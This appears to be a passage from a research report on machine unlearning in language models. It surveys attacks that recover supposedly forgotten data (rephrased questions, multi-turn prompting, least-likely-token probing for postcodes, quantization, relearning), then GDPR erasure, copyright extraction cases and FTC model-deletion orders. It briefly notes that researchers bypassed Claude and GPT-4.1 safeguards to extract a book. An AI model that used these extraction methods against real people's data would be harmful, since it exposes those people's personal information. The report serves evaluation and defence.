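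NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had a forget quality of at least 0.92 for every size of forget set. The prompt-based methods scored below 0.01 for 20 authors, and the researchers did not test them further. NPO and SimNPO failed on 20 authors in Kim and colleagues' tests, so the results depend heavily on the model and settings.

They then tested the four edited models harder, on the 40 questions about two authors the models had been edited to forget. They used a second language model to put each question in eight styles, such as role play, multiple choice and sentence completion, and to reword the question and try again when an attempt failed. A third model graded each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

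| Method | Forget quality (two authors) | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), Microsoft's summary of the work, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that is hard to recover. Nearly plain questions drew out the information 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so elaborate tricks were unnecessary. Multiple-choice questions drew it out least often, at 45% to 70%. Forget quality does not detect these leaks because it is not calculated from the text the model writes.

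The true rates may be lower. A person who judged ten of the replies without seeing the grader's decisions agreed with seven of them. In one case the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the grader still gave the reply 0.739. The study also compares the edited models with one that had forgotten nothing, rather than with one that had never read about the authors and would get some answers right by guessing. The paper's featured example of a leak is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. Other leaks could not have been guesses. For example, the model edited with NPO reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Some of the material had therefore survived, but the study does not show how much.

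Plain questions translated into seven other languages drew out forgotten material only 3% of the time. Gupta and colleagues measured word overlap for these questions instead of using the grader, so this rate is not comparable to the graded rate.

### Continuing the conversation

Ordinary users often tell a chatbot that it is wrong or ask whether it is sure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether this is enough to bring back forgotten knowledge, using four-option multiple-choice questions and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. After unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, both models were right about 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

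The researchers then told the models which of their answers were wrong and had them choose again from the remaining three options. Guessing would be right a third of the time, but the models were right 51% to 68% of the time. Including the questions they had answered correctly at first, their accuracy was 63% to 76%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In a second experiment, the models were only asked to reconsider their answers, without being told whether they were right. The Llama models' scores rose from about 25% to between 41% and 53%, and the Zephyr models' scores to between 25% and 37%. These results are stronger evidence than the higher scores in the first experiment, because the request did not narrow down the answer.

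RMU held up better, with recovery of 35% to 37% after the researchers ruled out the wrong answer. But it may have made the models less likely to change their answers without removing the knowledge. When told only that its answer was wrong, the Llama model edited with RMU chose a different one just 18% of the time. At higher learning rates, gradient ascent and NPO also reduced recovery, but the models almost stopped changing their answers.

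Earlier conversation also affected accuracy. A simulated user asked a series of questions, corrected any wrong answers, and then asked about the forgotten topic. Corrections on that topic might have taught the model something useful, but accuracy on the Llama models also rose when the earlier questions were on an unrelated subject and in a different format. On Zephyr, the multiple-choice format of the earlier questions seemed to matter more than their subject.

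### Reading the probabilities

Someone who has a model's weights can calculate the probability it assigns to each possible answer, including answers it would never give. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) used this access to look for personal data. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights to recite these details. They then used five methods to make the models forget one type of detail about a few people.

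Gradient ascent can reveal the information it is supposed to remove. A model that was not trained on a person's postcode might give each of the ten possible values for a digit a probability of 10%. Gradient ascent may push the probability of the true digit down to 0.001%, making it identifiable as the least likely of the ten.

After one version of gradient ascent, the 7-billion-weight model answered questions about forgotten postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then tried to recover the postcodes by always taking the least likely letter or digit, and scored 97% on a measure that counts matching characters. The forget set covered only five people, but the same procedure recovered nothing from a model retrained without their postcodes, so the recovered characters must have come from traces of the training data.

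Training the model to say "I don't know" left the true details near the top of its ranking of possible answers. Hu and colleagues scored birth-year errors from 0 for the exact year to 1 for 20 or more years off. When they let the model answer only with plausible years, its average error fell from 0.82 to 0.03, or about seven months. Details were harder to recover after NPO, but a search through many candidate postcodes still came closer to the true ones than random guesses did.

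An attacker would need the model's probabilities, the format of the data and some idea of which method the developer used. Comparing probabilities can also expose failures that ordinary multiple-choice tests miss. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on an Anthropic study of one hazardous topic, reports that 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

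### Compressing the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. Because developers do this routinely, forgotten material can return without anyone trying to recover it. A simple version rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step:

step = largest weight / 2^(bits − 1)

If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, four-bit compression rounds each weight to a multiple of 0.1. If unlearning lowered a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, both values would round to 0.3, so compression would undo the change. Eight-bit compression rounds to multiples of 0.00625, so the two values would round to different numbers.

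In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether compressing a model can recover forgotten material, using the news articles and Harry Potter books from the MUSE benchmark. Models unlearned with methods that included a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to four bits, they kept an average of 83%.

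The researchers attribute this to how little most unlearning methods change the weights. Benchmarks typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0001 to 0.0003 for ordinary training, and the retain loss limits the changes further. Both protect the model's general ability, but they also make the edit easy to erase. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that a change smaller than half a step is likely to disappear.

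Larger changes survive rounding but do more damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set, which reduced the recovery, but the results depended heavily on the settings. The newer method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) did better. After compression to four bits, the model's score for answers about the forgotten news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, and its score for the books fell by 5.4 points to 25.5. MUSE's retrained model scored 33.1 on the same news test, so even the higher score of 28.8 does not indicate that the model still knew the articles.

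The effect is not universal. In the experiments on personal data, Hu and colleagues recovered little by quantization alone.

### Training the model further

A relearning test trains an unlearned model briefly on more data and checks whether the forgotten material returns. The result means little if the extra data contain the answers, because any model improves at predicting text it is trained on. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues made a model with 6 billion weights forget a set of research abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy at predicting that text fell from 78.9% to as low as 60.3%, and one round of training on the same text brought it back to 76.9%. In some other runs, accuracy after relearning reached 83.8%, higher than before the unlearning, so the model must have learned something from the test itself.

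Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some published tests may teach a model the material again instead of revealing what it retained. Giving the same extra training to a model retrained without the material helps distinguish the two. Suppose an unlearned model answers 25% of the questions correctly, and 70% after 20 more training steps. If the retrained model also goes from 25% to 70%, the material is easy to learn. If it reaches only 35%, traces of the original training probably account for the 35-point difference between the two models.

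A model's failure to relearn material doesn't prove that the material was cleanly removed. Xu, Liu and colleagues used gradient ascent at a high learning rate to process 100 removal requests. This reduced their model's accuracy to zero, and further training raised it only to 2.1%. But the process had broken the model, which could no longer predict the text it was supposed to keep.

Deeb and Roger designed a test in 2024 that does not need a retrained model. The tester

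1. collects facts that give no clue to one another, such as different people's birthdays;
2. makes the model forget all of them;
3. trains it again on some of the facts;
4. asks about the others.

If training a model on some forgotten birthdays also restores others, the model must have retained them, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining for every unlearning method that had left the model generally useful.

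The researchers also checked that the test can find facts that are certainly still in the model. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an article about the work, reports that they trained names and birthdays into one set of layers and then applied gradient ascent only to other layers. The layers that had learned the birthdays never changed, and the test recovered the facts.

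In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the dates of twentieth-century events, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Unlearning with NPO reduced the model's accuracy from 68.4% to 27.9%. Training on four-fifths of the facts then brought its accuracy on the rest back to 63.4%. The dates of real events are less independent than birthdays, because knowing when a war began helps date its battles. Comparison with a retrained model would show how much of the recovery comes from such connections.

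### Why unrelated text can bring facts back

The extra training data doesn't have to contain any of the forgotten facts. Deeb and Roger found that training on chemistry questions could bring back forgotten knowledge about business. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that text on a related topic has little advantage over other text when models train for the same number of steps. A benchmark called BLUR had seemed to confirm the common explanation that related text revives the material, but its related data sets were larger, so models trained on them for more steps. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless placeholder text in Latin brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter.

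They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. To test this, they made a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names with two sets of training data. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions.

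The questions about different authors brought back far more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors recovered nothing, although many of them contained the forgotten names. The questions about different authors recovered names within a few steps, and they could not have taught the model those names because they never mention the forgotten authors.

The researchers traced this to the wording of the answers. Nearly every answer in the forget set begins with something like "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Unlearning made this opening much less likely but had a smaller effect on the names. Training on similar sentences restored the opening, and the model then produced the name.

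Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on the model's internal activations. A few directions, called dominant components, account for most of the variation in the activations, and many different texts share them. Most unlearning methods mainly change the activations along these directions, so training on almost any similar text can reverse the change. Their simplified theory gives

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × training steps)

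where c is a constant and the variance is that of the activations along the direction in question. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, the training that reverses 5% of the change along the weaker direction reverses over 99% along the stronger one. The two explanations are compatible, since a sentence pattern that recurs across many texts could well be one of these shared directions.

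### Methods meant to resist recovery

Sharpness-aware training aims for weights at which the model still forgets after small changes in any direction, which is meant to prevent a little further training from undoing the unlearning. Xiao and colleagues propose minor component unlearning, which removes the dominant components before calculating the forget loss so that the edit acts mainly on directions that are harder to reverse. They combined it with an earlier technique, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which filters shared directions out of the gradients. The table gives their results for the dates of historical events.

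| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After further training | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| NPO | 27.9% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 25.8% | 62.9% | 56.0% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU, sharpness-aware | 34.0% | 65.6% | 54.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU with CIR and minor components | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

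Sharpness-aware training made almost no difference. Combining CIR with minor components prevented nearly all of the recovery, mostly because of CIR. The researchers did not test whether the method also resists quantization or clever questioning. Resistance to further training also does not prove that the facts are gone. The article on Deeb and Roger's work notes that a model can be hard to fine-tune for other reasons, which makes their test harder to apply, and that attackers have broken every existing technique for making models hard to fine-tune.

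Yoon, Hong and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in the forget set in many ways, so that gradient ascent could not succeed just by suppressing one sentence pattern. After 50 steps of unlearning with the rephrased questions, training on questions about other authors brought back no names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, and so kept more of its other knowledge. It scored 0.31 on average on the authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.16 without rephrasing, though neither score is good. They tested only the kind of recovery that the remedy was designed to prevent, so other kinds may still work.

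Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is more likely to remove the old knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first trained an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. Although this is an ideal form of unlearning, a little further training brought the unwanted ability back. They then trained a new model with random starting weights on the outputs of an unlearned model. The new model learned the same behaviour without the hidden ability, because it had never had the old weights. A model trained this way can still learn any unwanted knowledge that appears in the unlearned model's outputs.

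A version that needs less computation starts from a copy of the unlearned model with partly randomised weights. More randomness makes the final model more robust, but the copy then needs more training to repair it. In tests with languages and arithmetic, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining, so the saving for a large model would be modest.

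## Personal data and the right to erasure

People in the European Union can demand deletion of their personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR. Legislators wrote the article with ordinary records in mind, and it does not mention trained models.

### What Article 17 requires

A person can require a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase data about them "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. The grounds most relevant to AI training are that the organisation used the data unlawfully, that the person has withdrawn consent, and that the person objects and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue using the data. The organisation normally has a month to respond.

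AI companies seldom have consent for text they collect from the web. They usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, notes in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that people have a right to object whenever a company relies on this basis, so objecting is the usual way to seek erasure.

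Article 17 has exceptions, including freedom of expression, some scientific research and legal claims. A newspaper can often keep an article online even if an AI company has to delete its copy. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. What is reasonable depends on cost and available technology, but the main duty to erase makes no allowance for cost.

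The duty to erase covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A stored web page about someone qualifies. The duty extends to a model trained on that page only if the model's weights also contain personal data.

### Whether weights contain personal data

The data protection authority in Hamburg argued that they do not. In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the authority reasons as follows:

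1. The name "Mia Müller" reaches the model as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
2. The model keeps only general patterns in how tokens follow one another, such as how often "ller" comes after "Mü".
3. In the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, information is personal if it "relates" to someone, as a vehicle identification number or an exam answer does. Neither the fragments nor the patterns point to a particular Mia Müller.

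The authority accepts that attackers have extracted training data from models, but doubts that this changes the legal position. A means of identification counts only if it is lawful and takes no disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise and may be illegal in Germany, and checking whether a plausible detail is real requires the original training data. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

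On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. A company may also use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. The training still has to comply with the GDPR, and the authority advises companies to add filters against extraction.

Five months later, the EDPB took a different position. It considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even in mathematical form. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the data:

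- that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model;
- that someone obtains it through queries, intentionally or not.

When judging whether a model is anonymous, regulators should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from it. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one open only to a company's employees. The company has to document why it considers the model anonymous. Passing a test against one kind of attack is evidence only about that kind. Some models, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

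Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak, because a text file also stores a name as separate characters, and the information lies in their order. A model that reliably reproduces that order has kept the information in another form. The argument about effort is better, especially for someone whose details appeared on one page and were probably never memorized. But the effort needed to extract personal data varies with the model and the person, which is a reason to judge each case separately, as the EDPB does. An attacker also doesn't always need the training data to verify what the model produces, since they can check a telephone number by calling it.

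The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes an intermediate view. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely users of a given application are to enter a prompt that elicits it.

Average scores are also inadequate evidence under the EDPB's standard, because the standard applies to every person in the data. The membership tests described earlier showed that a method can protect most examples while leaving others exposed.

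### What regulators can order

The EDPB considers that if a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the data set. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole data set, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator can consider the harm, the amount of data, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem. It can also order the company to erase unlawfully used data even if nobody has requested it.

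A company can limit the consequences of unlawful training by making the model anonymous. If it can show that operating the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the unlawful training should not affect it.

The EDPB also suggests voluntary safeguards. A company could wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object, or let people report prompts that make the model repeat their data. The EDPB also lists output filters and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", and does not rank removal above suppression. These safeguards can help a company justify its use of the data, but they do not prove that it has erased the data.

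The opinion guides regulators and does not decide any particular case. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, one of the best-known penalties, but Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI successfully challenged the fine in court.

### The Digital Omnibus and California's rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* quotes a passage from the proposal acknowledging that a model may "in some instances" retain personal data, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's position.

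The proposal includes a special rule for sensitive data, such as health information. According to the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), a company that finds such data in its training sets or model would have to remove them. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that if removal would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the company could instead keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that this would let sensitive data remain in AI systems.

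The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their own version in October 2026. As summarised in KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this version includes a new Article 88 bis that would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, and people could object whatever the legal basis. If deleting sensitive data is technically impossible, companies could use a filter instead. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that mentioning the right to object adds no protection, because the right would apply anyway.

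The Council also rejected a narrower definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this is law yet, and negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

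California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to establish that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The amendment does not specify how to delete that information from a model's weights. California's right to delete is narrower than Europe's, because it covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the law excludes much publicly available information. Californians therefore have a stronger claim to delete their chats with a company's chatbot than to delete personal information on web pages the company scraped.

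### One request, followed through

Suppose Anna Berg, a headteacher, appears on 300 web pages in a model's training data. Most carry the same news agency story about a dispute at her school, and 20 give her home address. She objects to the use of her data and asks the developer to erase it. None of the exceptions to the right to erasure applies.

The developer first has to find the pages. At 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about one in 20 million tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data. A search for her name might return 2,000 pages, most of them about other people called Anna Berg. It might also miss 40 pages about her that mention only "the headteacher" and the village. She will probably have to supply more personal details so that the developer can tell which pages are about her. Influence scores would help little because so many of the pages repeat the same story.

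The developer could replace her name and address with invented ones instead of deleting whole pages. The EDPB suggests this measure for training data.

A model retrained after this clean-up would not have learned the address, provided that the search had found all 20 pages. It could still have learned about the dispute from the 40 pages that the search missed, and might reveal it to a user who mentions Anna's job and village. It might also generate false claims about her, which deleting training data cannot reliably prevent. In a complaint filed in Norway in March 2025, a man reported that ChatGPT had described him as the convicted murderer of two of his sons and had included true details about his family.

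Few developers would spend millions of dollars on retraining a model for one request. Leaving Anna's data out of the next model, which the developer will train anyway, is far cheaper, but the current model stays in use unchanged. A quick edit to the current model might appear to work and still leave her address recoverable, as the tests on personal data described earlier showed.

An output filter could block any reply that contains her name. It would also block replies about everyone else called Anna Berg, and it would not stop the model from answering "Who runs the village school?" with a description of her. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write the name "David Mayer", which many people share. OpenAI attributed this to a tool that had flagged the name by mistake. A narrower filter could block only replies that contain both her name and her address, but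 the developer would then have to keep the address.

Anna's data may also be in other parts of the system. Xu and colleagues list search indexes, long-term memories, caches and records of AI agents' past actions, and point out that any of these can reintroduce information after a developer has changed the model.

| Where the data may remain | What the developer can do | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
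| Search index | Delete the pages and their index entries | The next web crawl may collect the pages again |
| Live web search | Leave out results about her | The pages are still on the publishers' sites |
| Stored memories and chats | Delete entries about her | They are in other users' accounts, such as those of parents at the school |
| Caches, backups and old checkpoints | Delete them or let them expire | Restoring an old copy restores her data |
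| Later models trained on the first model's outputs | Search the generated text, then retrain or edit the later models | The text may describe her without her name |
| Copies that other companies hold | Tell them about the request | The developer cannot check what they do |

Developers can easily overlook later models trained on an earlier model's output. Suppose the developer trains a smaller model on a million answers from the first one, and three of those answers contain Anna's address. The smaller model may learn the address even though none of the 300 pages was in its training data. Deleting those pages would not remove the address from the three answers, so the developer has to search the generated text separately.

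The developer also needs to keep Anna's name on a list of people who have objected. If it erased her name everywhere, future crawls could collect the pages again.

### What developers do with requests

In the documents they publish for users, developers generally don't offer to remove personal data from a model's existing weights. In its 2024 privacy policy for Europe, OpenAI warned that the technical complexity of its models might prevent it from correcting every false statement about a person. It instead offered a form for asking the company to remove personal information from ChatGPT's output, which is suppression rather than removal from the weights.

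According to Anthropic's August 2025 explanation of its consumer terms, a user who turns off training keeps past and future chats out of later training runs. This does not remove the data from models that Anthropic has already trained or from runs already under way.

Suppression can also be too crude to satisfy the person who asked for it. In a complaint filed in Austria in April 2024, a public figure objected that ChatGPT gave their date of birth incorrectly. According to noyb, which brought the complaint, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but not the date alone.

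### Which aim each duty calls for

Deleting stored pages and index entries is ordinary database work, and honouring an objection in future models requires filtering the training data. Correcting a false statement requires suppressing it or making a targeted edit to the model, because the statement may have no source in the training data.

Erasure is harder to apply to the weights. In Hamburg's view, suppressing outputs is enough once the company has deleted the training files. The EDPB's test depends on what anyone could learn about the person from the model, not on whether the model matches a retrained one. A model retrained without the 260 pages the developer found could therefore fail because of the other 40, while a model that still carries faint traces of all 300 could pass if nobody could obtain anything about Anna from it. The closest technical aim is knowledge removal limited to one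 person, with recovery tests as the evidence.

A filter alone is unlikely to pass the EDPB's test, because the test covers direct access to the model, which the developer always has even if the public does not.

Data removal in the strict sense is most appropriate when the training itself was unlawful, because the company should then not keep what it gained from the data. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) leaves the choice of remedy to regulators.

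The law does not clearly settle whether a filter is acceptable when a model's weights contain ordinary personal data and retraining would be disproportionately expensive. In guidance from February 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, accepted that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request, and said that it would otherwise consider which solutions are reasonably available to the developer. The Digital Omnibus would expressly allow a filter as a substitute for removal, but only for sensitive data such as medical history. If it passes in that form, the GDPR will still not specify when a filter is enough for ordinary personal data such as a home address.

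## Copyright claims and orders to delete a model

Copyright owners who want their work removed from a model must first show that the model contains it. The evidence is now strong for a few books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books, calculating how likely each model was to continue a passage from a book with exactly the next 50 tokens.

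This probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole passage 61% of the time. At 0.9, it will do so about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5, about once in a quadrillion. If a model can produce a passage even once in a few hundred attempts, it has almost certainly learned the passage from its training data, unless the text is a simple pattern such as a list of numbers.

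Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when given only its opening words. In an early version of the study, passages that this model would complete at least half of the time made up 42% of that book. They made up only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data. For an older Llama model of similar size, the Harry Potter figure was 4.4%.

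Commercial models differ just as much. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long, nearly word-for-word passages. Gemini and Grok complied with direct requests, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue.

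A model that refuses to recite a book may still have memorized it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books and tested them on 81 others. The models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some of those 81. All the models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer models.

### Whether the weights are a copy

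American copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* has asked for this in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. If a model's weights count as a copy of a newspaper's articles, such an order could cover the whole model.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that a model can contain a copy of a work it was trained on. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that appeared in ChatGPT's answers. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated the lyrics as reproductions both when memorized in the model and when they appeared in its answers. The court held that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis, covers the preparation of training data but not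 the training itself. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the court's finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models". The court did not think the details of how memorization works mattered.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and an appeal is pending, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In July 2026, the same court largely sided with GEMA against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno may not copy certain works or train on them without consent, but this ruling isn't final either.

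The English High Court reached a different result a week before the OpenAI ruling, in a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the judge's conclusion that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one. Getty has permission to appeal, and argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

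The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could point to lyrics the models had output, whereas Getty's argument on appeal does not depend on the weights containing any particular photograph. The English judge's description of weights as patterns would be hard to apply to Llama 3.1 70B's memorization of Harry Potter.

In India, the news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its articles until a full trial. The court refused in July 2026. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, the court held that storing articles during training is reproduction, even if temporary, but provisionally accepted it as fair dealing. The court left the question of memorization for the trial. The articles in ANI's examples were newer than the models' training data, so ChatGPT had probably retrieved them from the web when it answered.

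ANI has appealed, and *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the next hearing as 5 December 2026. OpenAI says that ANI's articles are a minuscule part of its training data. In an argument that also matters for removal, ANI asks how the public could then be harmed if OpenAI had to do without them. But if the share is that small, the articles may also have contributed little to the model.

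The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. Advocate General Szpunar gave the court non-binding advice in November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He thinks the court should not answer the questions about training, partly because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). According to Cornelißen (*EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026), he added that the text and data mining exception usually covers training if the developer had lawful access to the works. If the court adopts that reading, it will weaken part of the Munich ruling.

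More than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI are pending. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that American courts will find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.) Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of Harry Potter but not of *Sandman Slim*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a harder case because it reproduced nearly the whole Harry Potter book, but only after the researchers had defeated its safeguards. The Delhi court drew a similar line in distinguishing the GEMA case, partly because ordinary prompts had produced the lyrics in that case.

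### Model deletion from Cambridge Analytica onward

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models, mainly in privacy cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, issued its first such order in 2019. It required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data it had collected from Facebook users by deception, along with any algorithms or equations derived from that data. The company was already bankrupt, so the order mattered mostly as a precedent. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee (2025) counts at least nine further settlements with similar terms. The table lists some of the main ones.

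| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition | Photos from closed accounts, face data taken without consent, and models built with users' photos |
| WW International, 2022 | Collecting children's data in a weight-loss app without parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
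| Ring, 2023 | Letting staff view private home videos and using the videos to train algorithms | Unlawfully viewed videos and models derived from them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Unfair use of face recognition in shops | Images collected for the system and models derived from them |
| Avast, 2024 | Selling browsing data after promising to block tracking | The browsing data and algorithms derived from them |

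None of these companies had to destroy a large general-purpose language model.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI products. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. In December, the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a company that builds face recognition software. The settlement bars OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It does not require Clarifai, which was not a party, to delete the photos or any model trained on them.

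These cases suggest a change in attitude, but they are weak evidence that the FTC has abandoned model deletion, because the Rytr order had restricted a service without requiring the company to destroy a model.

### Deterrence and disproportion

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule because it requires a company to destroy any model derived even partly from unlawful data. The FTC does not have to show that the data improved the model or caused harm, or that the company knew the data were unlawful. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and one-millionth of its training data was unlawful. If all the data contributed equally, the unlawful part accounts for $100 of that cost, but the company must destroy the whole model.

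The comparison with disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers give up their gains, therefore works poorly for large models. Disgorgement must be proportionate to the gains, and the gains must result from the wrong. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC's orders so far may have been reasonable, but he worries that private claimants will ask for the same remedy, and that small claims will become enormous because a company could lose its most valuable asset. He proposes that courts consider how culpable the company was, how deletion would affect everyone involved, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

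The case for deleting a model rests mainly on deterrence. Companies can profit greatly from unlawful data, and they usually have some chance of not being caught. If a company expects to gain $50 million and has a one in five chance of being caught, a fine has to exceed $250 million to make the violation unprofitable. Erasing only the data may not hurt the company, because the trained model keeps working. With the same chance of being caught, losing a model worth $400 million would cost the company $80 million on average, which is more than it expects to gain. Deletion also means the regulator doesn't have to measure how much the data contributed, which is difficult.

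This threat works best against a company that knowingly built a product on unlawful data. A developer that trains on trillions of words cannot check every source, so the threat could also discourage it from using lawful data. The strongest argument for Wilf-Townsend's approach is that it reserves the threat for deliberate violations.

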